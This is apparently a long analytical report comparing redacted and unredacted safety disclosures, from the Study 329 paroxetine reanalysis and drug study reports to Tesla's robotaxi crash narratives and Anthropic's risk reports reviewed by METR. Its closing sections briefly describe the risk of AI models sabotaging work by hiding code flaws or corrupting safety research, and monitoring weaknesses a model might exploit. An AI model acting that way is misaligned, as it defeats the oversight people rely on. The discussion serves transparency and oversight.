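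SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran Study 329 at 12 North American centres in the 1990s. For eight weeks, 275 adolescents with major depression took paroxetine (sold as Paxil or Seroxat), imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo. In their 2001 article on the trial, Martin Keller and his co-authors called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective" (quoted in Doshi, 2015). In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle US charges that included promoting the drug unlawfully for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

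In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial and found that neither drug worked better than the placebo. One of the trial's two main measures was how far patients' scores fell on a standard depression scale. The average fall was 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The difference of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance (P = 0.20), and the company had designed the trial to detect a difference of 4.

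GSK's own study report contains the same results. The article's claim of benefit rested on four other measures, which do not appear in any version of the trial protocol. GSK had put both documents on its website, so anyone could check the claim without patient records or special access.

### A thousand hours at a remote desktop

The harms were more difficult to check. Le Noury and colleagues noticed that some adverse events in the study report's patient narratives were missing from its listings, so they asked GSK for the case report forms. After negotiation, the company provided all 275 forms, about 77,000 pages, with identifying details removed. It also approved the team's analysis plan.

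The team could read the forms only through a remote desktop that displayed one page at a time and did not allow printing. In practice, one person had to do nearly all the reading. Reading 93 forms, 34% of the total, took about a thousand hours. The team chose the forms of the 85 patients who had withdrawn from the trial and eight others who had become suicidal. At the same pace, the other 182 forms would have taken almost 2,000 hours.

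At least 1,000 pages were also missing from the forms the team read. One form had a note that pages 114 to 223 were missing, with no reason given. Those pages could have been removed deliberately or misfiled. But awkward access kept the team from reading two-thirds of the forms, which probably deprived them of more evidence than the missing pages did.

### Five suicidal patients, then seven, then eleven

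| | 2001 article | Company's study report | 2015 reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, paroxetine (93 patients) | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| The same, placebo (87 patients) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All adverse events, paroxetine | 265 | 338 | 481 |
| All adverse events, placebo | 207 | 277 | 330 |

The article's totals are lower partly because it listed only adverse events that affected more than 5% of patients. The company's coding system mostly recorded suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability", which the article grouped with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system". It counted 115 events in that group on paroxetine and 65 on placebo. Without the headaches and dizziness, the totals are 61 and 15. Headaches were so common in both groups of patients that they made the difference between the drug and the placebo hard to see.

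The count of suicidal patients rose from seven to eleven mainly because the team recoded the doctors' original descriptions and counted events that occurred while patients were coming off the drug. For this it used the study report, including the narratives and patient listings. Other accounts overstate the role of the case report forms. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, for example, describes them as the records that enabled the team to recategorise events as suicidality.

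The forms helped explain why patients left the trial. The study report listed suicidality as the reason for none of the withdrawals from the paroxetine group during the main phase, while the reanalysis listed it for five. The forms also contained 23 adverse events on paroxetine and ten on placebo that the company had never copied into its listings. These raised the two counts by 17% and 15%, so the comparison between the groups hardly changed. But 12 of the 23 on paroxetine were psychiatric, compared with four of the ten on placebo.

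The team did not run statistical tests on the harms, because it knew of no valid way to interpret them. Still, a rough check with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives P = 0.21 for the article's figures on suicidal patients, 0.07 for the study report's and 0.02 for the reanalysis. A reader of the article could reasonably have attributed the difference to chance, but a reader of the reanalysis would find that harder. The last figure is fragile because, as the team acknowledged, others might classify three of the cases or treat the withdrawal period differently.

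### What the original authors and GSK replied

Nine of the original authors rejected the reanalysis in a letter that Healy (2015), in *Study 329*, reproduced on his blog with his own reply. They said that the academics, not the company, had added the extra measures of benefit because specialists had come to doubt that the original scale suited young people. They also said this happened before anyone knew which patients were on which drug. If so, the additions are easier to defend than they look. But the reanalysis team, which included Healy, had repeatedly asked GSK for a document from the time that would confirm this, and never received one. Healy adds that GSK itself described the trial as negative when submitting it to the FDA in 2002.

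On harms, the nine authors pointed out that the newer coding dictionary did not exist when they did the study, and objected that the reanalysis required statistical proof of benefits but not of harms. The first point is a fair defence of the company's old codes, but it does not explain why the article grouped headaches with emotional lability when the study report had kept them separate.

The critics also had competing interests. Healy had been an expert witness against GSK in lawsuits over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid his colleague Jon Jureidini to analyse company documents. They dealt with this partly by publishing their data and a record of each step, so that others could check their work.

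GSK told Reuters that it had helped the researchers by providing detailed data, and it agreed that young people should not take paroxetine. Kelland notes in *Analysis of Antidepressant Paxil Finds Data on Teen Risk Was Held Back* that British regulators had advised against such use in 2003 and that the FDA had required its strongest warning since 2004. The reanalysis therefore corrected the scientific record long after the official advice had changed.

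The journal took even longer to act, attaching an expression of concern to the article in September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher to force a retraction. A judge dismissed the case, and the journal had not finished its own review by April 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

### Thirty-five study reports, graded by redaction

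Researchers picked Study 329 because they already suspected the article was misleading, so it can't show how common such problems are. *Benefits and harms of Risperidone and Paliperidone for treatment of patients* (Hodkinson, Heneghan and colleagues, 2021), a review of two antipsychotics, covers many more trials and also grades the redactions. It used study reports on 35 placebo-controlled trials with 12,316 patients. Nearly all the reports came from a Yale University project that gives researchers access to Johnson & Johnson's trial data.

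| Level of redaction | Typical removals | Study reports |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Patient numbers and investigators' names | 3 |
| Medium | Case narratives in the appendix | 29 |
| High | Pages of the main report, some outcome data, or both | 3 |

These grades describe what was missing but don't explain why. Privacy is a clear reason to remove names and probably explains most of the missing narratives, as it did under EMA's Policy 0070. It is a less convincing reason to remove results for whole groups of patients, so the three highly redacted reports could contain commercial redactions, although the grades alone don't prove that they do.

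Even so, the redacted reports contained far more evidence of harm than the journal articles. They recorded 650 serious adverse events, compared with 82 in the articles, and 4,434 adverse events of all kinds, compared with 2,296. One reason for the gap is that the articles gave usable figures for serious events in only 20 of the 33 trials they covered. Leaving out the narratives removed details of individual cases but kept most of the counts.

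More events did not necessarily make the drugs look more dangerous relative to placebo. The review compared the relative risks from each type of document and found no significant difference. If an article reports ten cases on a drug and five on placebo, and the study report has 80 and 40, the relative risk is two in both. But chance could easily produce the first difference and almost certainly not the second. The study reports revealed significantly higher risks of movement disorders and weight gain. The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that the documents agree, because the articles reported so few events.

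Other harms were missing from the study reports because the company listed only adverse events that affected more than a set share of a treatment group. The threshold was 5% in 22 reports and 2% in the other 13. At the 5% threshold, eight people in a group of 160 could have the same side effect without the report listing it. Johnson & Johnson has faced more than 13,500 lawsuits over its alleged failure to disclose that risperidone can cause hormonal problems, including breast growth in boys. A threshold like this could easily hide a side effect of that kind, and the report would contain no redaction to show that something was left out. Hodkinson and colleagues could partly get around the thresholds because they had electronic records on individual patients for 34 of the 35 trials.

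The fuller documents sometimes also helped the company. When reviewers had rated an aspect of a trial's design at high risk of bias, the study report let them change the rating to low in 36% of cases. A company that withholds its methods can therefore make a sound trial look worse than it was.

### What sponsors blacked out in protocols

Protocols are a cleaner test of commercial redaction, because a sponsor writes them before the trial begins and they contain no patient records. In 2018 Marquardsen and colleagues published a study of protocols that Danish research ethics committees had approved between October 2012 and March 2013. They received 17 protocols with redactions and nine without. The company refused access in five other cases, and documents were missing in another three.

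The redactions were most widespread in sections describing the parts of a drug trial that often go wrong. Sponsors removed details of how they would define outcomes, detect and analyse adverse events, handle missing data and decide whether to stop early. They also hid their own access to incoming results and the investigators' rights to publish. The researchers could find no legitimate reason for these redactions, and noted that the same company redacted different information in different protocols.

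That inconsistency is the best evidence of overclaiming, since a company that knows what its secrets are should protect the same ones each time. The conclusion that no redaction was legitimate goes beyond the evidence. Some of these trials were new, and a competitor could learn from a rival's plans before the results were out. The sample was also small, and one of the researchers, Peter Gøtzsche, is a prominent critic of the drug industry.

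But Study 329 shows how much readers can lose if a study's plan is redacted. The reanalysis team could tell that four measures of benefit were added late because it had the original protocol. If SmithKline Beecham had blacked out the list of outcomes, the article would have been much harder to challenge. An AI developer could likewise publish its 30 failures in 400 tests but redact the plan it wrote beforehand. Readers would not know whether it had planned 400 tests or had run 600 and left out a bad batch.

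### Finding the trials in the first place

Companies can remove more evidence by not supplying documents than by redacting them. *Index of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine industry clinical study programmes* (Jørgensen, Gøtzsche and Jefferson, 2018) describes an attempt to review the HPV vaccines when the researchers could find no public list of the trials. They spent about ten months building one from 45 trial registers, regulators' files and journal databases. They then asked the four manufacturers to check it, but only GSK supplied information. The finished index had 206 studies, a fifth of which they could confirm from only one source.

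The three researchers published their review of the study reports in 2020. By then they had obtained 24 of the 50 reports they wanted, and in those they judged that the reporting of serious harms was incomplete for 72% of participants. A meta-analysis of study reports should be more complete than one based on articles, but this one still lacked half of its material, mostly because reports never arrived. These figures are not evidence that the vaccines are unsafe.

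Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care asks drug companies for study reports when it assesses a medicine, but they can refuse. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* (Wieseler, McGauran and colleagues, 2012) says that the institute had reports for 101 of 268 studies (38%). The institute then checked how often study reports and journal articles gave complete information on 12 items, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments and what adverse events occurred. The study reports did so for 90% of items, and the journal articles for 46%.

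Commercial secrecy was sometimes the stated reason for withholding a report entirely. In 2007 EMA refused to give two Danish researchers the study reports and protocols for two anti-obesity drugs, partly to protect commercial interests. They complained to the European Ombudsman, who publicly criticised the agency, and they received the documents in February 2011, before EMA adopted Policy 0070.

Even when documents are available, few researchers ask for them. *The use of clinical study reports to enhance the quality* (Hodkinson, Dietz and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 160 people, nearly all of whom had written or edited Cochrane reviews. Only 20 had requested or used regulators' documents, and 133 had never considered it. The respondents chose to take part, so the share of all reviewers who have requested or used these documents may well be lower.

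| Where the 20 reviewers sent requests | Requests | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| EMA | 10 | 7 |
| FDA | 9 | 5 |
| Larger drug companies | 8 | 6 |
| Smaller drug companies | 9 | 3 |

Respondents most often named limited access as a barrier, followed by a lack of guidance and the time involved, though the numbers are too small for a firm ranking. Better redaction rules would help only with access. An AI regulator that published safety reports thousands of pages long might also have to pay reviewers to read them.

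### The FDA's rejection letters

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies. For many years it kept these letters confidential, so investors and doctors normally had only the company's press release. Peter Lurie, later Charles Seife's expert witness against the FDA, was working at the agency when he and his colleagues compared the letters with the press releases. Their study, published in *The BMJ* in 2015, covered 61 letters from 2008 to 2013.

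The letters contained 687 separate statements about deficiencies, and the press releases matched 93 of them (14%). In 11 cases the company issued no press release. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the corresponding press releases mentioned this. Press releases are much shorter than the letters and can't be expected to match them fully, but they had room for the single sentence needed to report the deaths.

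The study measures what readers lose when they have to rely on a company's own summary, much as they do under SB 53 and the EU's code.

In July 2025 the FDA changed its practice and published about 200 past letters for products it had since approved. In September it added letters for products it had not approved and promised to release new ones promptly. It removes trade secrets, other confidential commercial information and personal data before publishing any letter. Anyone could now repeat Lurie's comparison using the redacted letters instead of press releases. If those letters still show most of the safety and efficacy deficiencies, a regulator's redacted letter would be a much better source than anything the company writes about it.

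### Are harms harder to check than benefits?

Study 329 suggests that readers need records of individual cases more to assess harms than to assess benefits. Le Noury and colleagues concluded that they could reanalyse the drug's benefits from the study report alone, but needed the case report forms to analyse harms properly. A plausible reason is that a trial defines its main benefit in advance and measures it the same way for everyone, while harms are often unexpected, so a doctor has to notice each one, describe it and decide what to call it.

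There is fairly good evidence for the narrower claim that patient-level text matters for assessing harms. The re-examination of suicidal events in Study 329 depended on doctors' descriptions, and the Tamiflu review found misclassified events in a similar way. But much of this text was in the study reports themselves. Losing the narratives and listings would have damaged the count of suicidal patients in Study 329 more than losing the case report forms. The narratives and listings are also the parts that companies most often remove to protect privacy.

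The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that benefits survive redaction better than harms. The German institute also reviewed reboxetine, another antidepressant, after a public dispute led the manufacturer to hand over its study reports. According to Wieseler and colleagues, the published data had overestimated the drug's benefit by up to 115% compared with placebo and up to 23% compared with other antidepressants, and had underestimated its harms. Some of the missing data came from trials the company had never published, and the loss of a whole trial can distort benefits as badly as harms. The antipsychotics review likewise found a smaller benefit in the individual patient data than earlier reviews had found in journal articles.

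None of these studies isolates the effect of redaction. They compare articles with study reports, or study reports with underlying records, and these documents differ in many ways besides redaction. A direct test would give one group of reviewers full reports and another group redacted versions of the same reports, then compare their conclusions on benefits and harms. Until someone does this, the claim that harms are more vulnerable rests mainly on one closely studied trial and a sensible explanation.

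If this holds for AI, a published count of 30 failures in 400 tests would not be enough, because readers would also need to know whether the other 370 answers were safe. A developer could let an outsider read a random sample of them. If the outsider checked 60 and found no mistakes, up to about 5% of the 370 could still be misclassified, or roughly 18 more failures. The true failure rate might then be as high as 12%, compared with the published 7.5%.

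## Tesla's crash reports before and after the redactions were lifted

Tesla's robotaxi crash reports come closer than any of the drug studies to isolating the effect of redaction. For most of a year, Tesla withheld its written account of every crash. It released those accounts in May 2026, so anyone can now compare the same reports with and without them.

### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required these reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order 2021-01. The order names 106 companies and covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving in at least some conditions. "Level 2" driver-assistance systems steer and control speed, but a human must stay attentive throughout. The Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving" software in customers' Teslas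 is Level 2.

A company must report a crash if the system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it, and if it was serious enough. For both kinds of system, that includes any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Robotaxi operators must also report crashes that lead to a vehicle being towed, and many that cause only minor damage.

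NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, relaxed these duties. Companies now have five days to report the worst crashes, some of which previously had a one-day deadline. A robotaxi crash that causes $1,000 of damage or less, and none of the serious outcomes, must be reported only if the robotaxi hit something or no other vehicle was involved. If a van scratches a stopped robotaxi, for example, the crash may go unreported. The database therefore captures a larger share of the minor crashes that robotaxis cause than of those that other drivers cause.

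NHTSA publishes most of each report in a monthly spreadsheet, including the city, the month, the vehicle's speed, what it collided with and the worst injury. A company can claim confidentiality for only three fields, which the 2025 amendment left unchanged:

- the version of the driving software
- whether the vehicle was within its "operational design domain", the roads and conditions the system is designed for
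- the narrative, a written account of what happened

For everything else, NHTSA told companies in advance that it would publish the information and gave no assurance of secrecy, citing *Argus Leader*. To protect a narrative, a company must bracket the confidential words and send a letter justifying the claim, which the order says should be "narrowly tailored". According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency keeps the text secret until its chief counsel rules on the claim, so the text stays secret if nobody rules.

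### Ten months of blank narratives

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee called a safety monitor in each car. Electrek's *Tesla is trying to hide 3 Robotaxi accidents* shows how little the public learned about the first three crashes. The public reports showed that all three happened in July and that one caused a minor injury. Instead of a narrative, each report had NHTSA's standard notice that the text might contain confidential business information.

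Tesla withheld the narrative in every robotaxi crash report until May 2026, while Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility published theirs. Noah Washington, a motoring journalist at Torque News, counted 697 reported incidents for Waymo, whose narratives often exceeded 200 words.

Other companies used the exception before Tesla did. NHTSA noted in an earlier summary that "multiple reporting entities" had claimed confidentiality for the three fields. Washington quotes Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, who told Congress in 2023 that the redactions seemed to go beyond real business secrets.

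### Tesla's argument for secrecy

Two of Tesla's letters to NHTSA set out its legal argument for confidentiality. They concern follow-up material on crashes rather than the crash narratives, but a claim for the narratives would rest on the same law. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) asked why Tesla had reported many crashes months late, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked the agency to keep parts of Tesla's answer secret. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) makes much the same case for data on eight reported crashes.

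Tesla invokes Exemption 4 and the *Argus Leader* test. It says that it guards the material even within the company, and that NHTSA has long treated such information as confidential and has given Tesla "at least some assurances" of privacy. Tesla argues that competitors could use the material to improve their own software and crash investigations, and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand.

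Tesla's argument for withholding narratives is stronger than critics tend to admit. The test under *Argus Leader* depends on how the owner of the information customarily treats it, so Waymo's openness does not defeat Tesla's claim. NHTSA's warning that it would publish the rest of each report did not cover the narratives, which a company could reasonably take as some assurance that they would stay confidential. A rival who read every narrative in order might also learn which manoeuvres Tesla's software still got wrong and how often it needed human help.

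The argument does not justify withholding whole narratives, though, because the fact that an SUV hit a stopped car is not a secret, even if a sentence about how the software detects obstacles might be. NHTSA had told companies to bracket only the specific words they wanted to protect. Waymo's openness suggests that publishing ordinary accounts of crashes does a company little commercial harm. Fear of a smear is an even weaker reason to withhold them, since the D.C. Circuit held in *CREW* that the consequences of bad publicity do not make information commercial.

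### What the 17 narratives added

Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* and Alvarez's *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (2026) describe all 17 crashes. Several of NHTSA's records are available through Platform Aeronaut, a site that tracks robotaxis. In one of them, *Report 13781-11507*, Tesla states that its update made no material changes to the facts and only removed the confidentiality.

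In the last column below, "better" means the text gave a cause other than a driving mistake by Tesla. "Worse" means it revealed a mistake that the public fields had neither confirmed nor ruled out, and "same" means it confirmed what those fields already suggested.

| Month | Public fields | What the narrative added | Did the software err? | Effect for Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2025 | SUV, 2 mph, injury with hospital visit | SUV hit the robotaxi from behind as it gave way | No | Better |
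| Jul 2025 | Fixed object, 8 mph, minor injury | Remote operator drove over a kerb into a metal fence | It had stopped and was not moving on | Worse |
| Jul 2025 | SUV, 0 mph | SUV rolled into it at a red light | No | Better |
| Sep 2025 | Fixed object, 6 mph | It drove into a metal chain at a car park entrance | Yes | Same |
| Sep 2025 | Car, 6 mph | Car reversed into it, going the wrong way | No | Better |
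| Sep 2025 | Cyclist, 0 mph | Pedicab clipped its mirror at a red light | No | Better |
| Sep 2025 | Animal, 27 mph | Dog ran into the road; the robotaxi slowed and steered away | No | Better |
| Oct 2025 | Property damage, 18 mph | Its mirror hit a parked trailer's hitch | Yes | Worse |
| Nov 2025 | Scooter, 0 mph | Scooter hit it from behind in stopped traffic | No | Better |
| Dec 2025 | Fixed object, 17 mph | Uneven road punctured a tyre, which touched a kerb as it pulled over | Arguable | Better |
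| Jan 2026 | Pole, 1 mph | It backed into an electricity pole after finding an alley blocked | Yes | Same |
| Jan 2026 | Fixed object, 2 mph | It backed into a kerb while parking | Yes | Same |
| Jan 2026 | Heavy truck, 4 mph | Its mirror hit a parked tow truck | Yes | Worse |
| Jan 2026 | Bus, 0 mph | Turning bus swiped it at a red light | No | Better |
| Jan 2026 | Fixed object, 9 mph | Remote operator drove into a construction barricade | It had needed help with navigation | Worse |
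| Mar 2026 | Car, 0 mph | Car behind drove into it at a junction | No | Better |
| Mar 2026 | Pickup truck, 0 mph | Pickup behind drove into it at a stop sign | No | Better |

Of the 17 crashes, ten looked better for Tesla once the text was public, four looked worse and three looked much the same. Others might classify a few differently. Alvarez, for example, counts the dog and the puncture among the crashes in which the robotaxi hit something. But another road user clearly ran into the robotaxi in eight crashes, and the software made a clear driving mistake in only five.

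Washington counted 18 filings, whereas Electrek counted 17 separate incidents and Alvarez lists 17 different report numbers. NHTSA warns that one crash can produce several reports, which may explain the extra filing. But that cannot fully explain the discrepancies, because Washington also counts four collisions with SUVs and the narratives describe only two.

Alvarez and Electrek also disagree on the date of the puncture, which Alvarez puts in January and Electrek in December. Electrek is probably right, because Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Tesla's batch of five new crashes included at least one from December, and NHTSA's records date the other four to January, including the bus crash in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-13648*.

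### Who was driving

The most important finding is that two crashes happened while a person was driving the car remotely. In July 2025 a safety monitor asked for help because the car was not moving. A remote operator took over and drove it "up the curb and made contact with a metal fence", as quoted in Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In January 2026 another operator hit a construction barricade after a similar request. Remote staff at other companies typically advise the driving software instead of steering the car.

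The public fields had misled readers about who was driving. Both reports listed the automated system as "verified engaged", so a reader would naturally have blamed the software. The entry was accurate under the order, which counts a system as engaged if it was active in the 30 seconds before the crash. In April, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, had asked NHTSA to separate remote driving from remote assistance in the form and to add a field showing whether a person was driving at the moment of impact (IIHS, 2026).

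In these two crashes, Tesla's software got stuck, and the backup then made things worse. A company that wants to remove safety monitors has to fix both problems, so the crashes are bad for Tesla, though not mainly because of how its software drives.

The narratives also clarified how serious some crashes were. In September 2025 the public data listed no injuries for the crash in which an SUV hit a robotaxi that was giving way. A later version listed a minor injury with hospitalisation, which sounds alarming without the narrative's explanation that the safety monitor later reported pain and sought a medical evaluation. For two other crashes, Alvarez notes that Tesla had corrected initial reports that airbags had gone off and the car had been towed away.

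### What analysts had concluded

Tesla had reported 14 crashes by mid-February 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). An estimate quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026) put the fleet's total distance at about 800,000 miles, which works out to one crash every 57,000 miles. Gioino compared the robotaxis with human drivers and noted that redactions hid further details (*By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, 2026).

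The narratives make that comparison less informative, but they do not refute it. Five of the 14 crashes involved a plain mistake by the software, or about one every 160,000 miles. That rate cannot fairly be compared with a human crash rate that includes crashes of every cause. The safety monitors may also have prevented other crashes, which would make the software look better than it was.

Severity is also a problem, because people rarely report a scraped mirror to the police. In a forthcoming study of highly automated vehicles, IIHS excluded 25% of the records it examined, for example because a human was driving or no crash had happened. It then excluded 78% of the remaining crashes as milder than those people typically report to police, which left about one record in six. Tesla's robotaxi crashes may not have the same mix of severity, but comparing a count that includes every scrape with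 police data will probably exaggerate the danger.

Washington's search for patterns in the redacted reports shows the limits of the public fields. He suggested that the SUV collisions raised questions about how Tesla's software detected vehicles beside it, but the narratives show that both SUVs hit the robotaxi from behind. He also thought that five collisions with fixed objects might point to a weakness in the camera-only system. Remote operators caused two of those five and a puncture led to another, leaving two that could support his suspicion. The suspicion had some basis, since robotaxis driven by the software also hit a pole, a trailer hitch and a parked truck, but the public fields could not show which collisions supported it.

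Careful readers could still learn a lot without the narratives. Six of the 17 reports gave the robotaxi's speed as 0 mph, so it had not driven into anything in those crashes. In February, Insurance Journal could tell that the robotaxi in the bus crash had been stationary and that two others had backed into objects. But readers could not tell why a stationary car had stopped, so they could not distinguish a normal wait at a red light from a dangerous fault, such as stopping for no reason in moving traffic.

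Electrek had long criticised the redactions while saying that most of the crashes were probably not Tesla's fault. In July 2026 it concluded that Tesla, by ending the redactions, "made its own safety record look better, not worse" (Electrek, 2026). The count supports this, because most of the evidence the redactions hid was in Tesla's favour, but the remote crashes were a real embarrassment.

The redacted versions did badly on the most important of the report's three measures. Tesla withheld at most three fields from a long form, but one of them was the account of what happened. The acceptance rate can't be calculated because NHTSA publishes no tally of its decisions. The redacted versions fail the same-conclusion test on who caused the crashes and, in the two remote-driving cases, on who was driving. California's annual summaries of AI incidents could have the same weakness. For example,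 a statement that models were involved in five cyberattacks would not tell readers whether a person had directed the models.

### Driver-assistance reports are still closed

Tesla has not lifted the redactions on its reports about customers' cars, some of which describe fatal crashes. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* found that, as of October 2026, Tesla accounted for about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes. Tesla had withheld 99.9% of its narratives, and it had withheld the software version and the operating-area field on virtually all reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost no narratives.

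Tesla's large share of the reports does not prove that its cars are more dangerous. Its customers probably drive more miles with these systems than anyone else's, and its cars send back more data after a crash. Other makers may never hear of a crash, and knowing less about their crashes makes it easier for them to be open. Consumer Reports (2026) cites a federal investigation which found that Ford learned of one fatal crash two weeks later, from a social media post.

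Electrek has used the remaining public fields to match nine fatal crashes to local news stories. It converts the time in Tesla's report to local time, then checks the city, the vehicle and the death against press coverage. None of the original stories mentioned driver assistance. The matching is slow, but it shows that a report can reveal important information even without its narrative.

Two of the nine show the limits of this method. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Model 3s that stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both drivers died. Tesla's reports list driver assistance as verified engaged and the speed as 0 mph, the same as for the robotaxis waiting at red lights.

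The software might have braked for no reason, or stopped because the driver had become unresponsive. The driver might also have stopped the car, since under the 30-second rule "engaged" does not prove the system was in control at that moment. The narrative might explain why the car stopped, and the software version might show whether other owners were running the same program. Without them, readers can't tell whether the stop involved a possible defect or a medical emergency.

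Tesla chose which set of reports to open, and it chose the one in which most of the crashes were minor and often someone else's fault. The narratives in the thousands of closed reports could show a similar pattern or a much worse one.

The May release may have weakened Tesla's legal position on the closed reports. Tesla has a harder time claiming that it customarily keeps crash narratives private when it publishes them for its robotaxis. It could answer that customers' cars are a different business and that it has never published crash narratives for them, which might be enough under *Argus Leader*.

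### Has NHTSA ever refused a claim?

NHTSA's public notices on the order do not mention the agency refusing any confidentiality claims. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote that NHTSA appeared to have the power to reject such claims but not to be using it against Tesla. They asked why the agency let Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). "All details" was an exaggeration, since most fields were public and the robotaxi narratives had become public a month earlier, but the question was fair for the driver-assistance reports.

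Consumer Reports had argued that details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever" be confidential, and IIHS had asked NHTSA to forbid companies to redact whole narratives. In May, NHTSA replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it was bound by federal law on confidential information and would keep the order as it was, but promised to continue reviewing companies' claims. The law may explain why NHTSA cannot release a narrative while a claim is pending, but not why the chief counsel could not reject a claim that covers an entire narrative.

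Tesla's reason for making the robotaxi narratives public is also unclear. Tesla filed the updated reports itself, which suggests the decision was voluntary, but NHTSA could have pressed it in private. In a later record, Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15342* from June 2026, the whole narrative is public but still enclosed in the brackets companies use to claim confidentiality. NHTSA might have refused the claim, but Tesla may have added the brackets out of habit, since it filed Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15809* without them the same month.

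Tesla's robotaxi crash narratives were still public in the autumn. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026, about a robotaxi in Dallas that hit a pothole at about 29 mph. A passenger later reported seeking medical care. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla had also disclosed another remote-operator collision in July.

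Tesla still keeps other safety information from the public. In November NHTSA published the company's answers to 21 questions about whether its new Cybercab meets federal safety standards. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version contained no information. In Europe, the Dutch regulator that approved Tesla's supervised driving software in April kept its safety review secret at the company's request, according to Popa.

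NHTSA plans to turn the Standing General Order into a permanent regulation. It could then add the basic facts of a crash to the fields it always publishes, including who was driving, who hit whom and why a stationary vehicle had stopped. Companies could still redact a sentence about how their software works, but they could not withhold the rest.

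## Anthropic's risk report and the reviewer who saw withheld material

Tesla let readers judge its redactions by publishing the withheld text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has kept parts of its risk reports private but let METR read some of those parts and publish an opinion. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. In an unredacted review like this one, an outsider reads the full document, or the material missing from the public version, and reports publicly on it.

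### What a risk report contains and leaves out

In a risk report, Anthropic presents its evidence on how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. It produces these reports under its own voluntary policy, not a law. Version 3.4 of that policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and has sections on redactions, the choice of external reviewers and the access they get. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, the updated policy requires Anthropic to disclose any redactions in a public risk report. It also lets the company split the unredacted review among several reviewers, in which case perhaps no one outside Anthropic would see the whole report.

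Anthropic's voluntary *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also discusses unreleased models. The transparency reports that SB 53 requires cover only released ones.

Anthropic explained its redactions most clearly in a pilot report on sabotage by AI models. It said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it (Anthropic, 2025). Neither ground concerns privacy. The second is closer to CCI than to the narrower category of trade secrets, but it also requires weighing the public benefit of disclosure, which neither SB 53 nor Exemption 4 does. Its weakness is that Anthropic itself decides whether the public benefit is large enough.

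In the August 2026 report, Anthropic withheld details of some weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data. The security reason is good, because a model with access to the details might exploit those weaknesses.

Anthropic's redaction marks are not always informative. The contents list of its February 2026 report has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know that an appendix is missing but not what it was about. Anthropic also withheld an incident from its August report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* names that incident as one of three things that would help settle doubts about the report.

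### The 2025 trial run

The pilot report covered Claude Opus 4 and the slightly newer Opus 4.1. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of either model sabotaging its work in a way that later contributed to a catastrophe, for example by hiding flaws in code or corrupting safety research. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that the nonprofit received the redacted and unredacted versions in August 2025 and published its opinion that October.

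Anthropic asked METR to comment on the redactions as well as the report's argument. METR considered the scope of the redactions, whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them, whether they were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether any affected its disagreements with the report. It found the redactions relatively small and justified on balance. They covered Anthropic's training methods and data filtering, the differences between generations of its models, and the state of its internal research. METR also confirmed that the public version marked every redaction, which readers of that version couldn't check themselves.

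This differs from an acceptance rate because METR could not refuse a redaction. It did persuade Anthropic to publicly describe some of the withheld material. The redacted text included an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR considered these the only redactions that mattered to its assessment.

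The public version did well on the same-conclusion test for Opus 4, since METR found the published evidence strong enough to conclude that sabotage risk was low. For Opus 4.1, METR relied partly on the redacted information. It also could not directly verify the computing estimates, so for those readers had to trust METR, which had to trust Anthropic.

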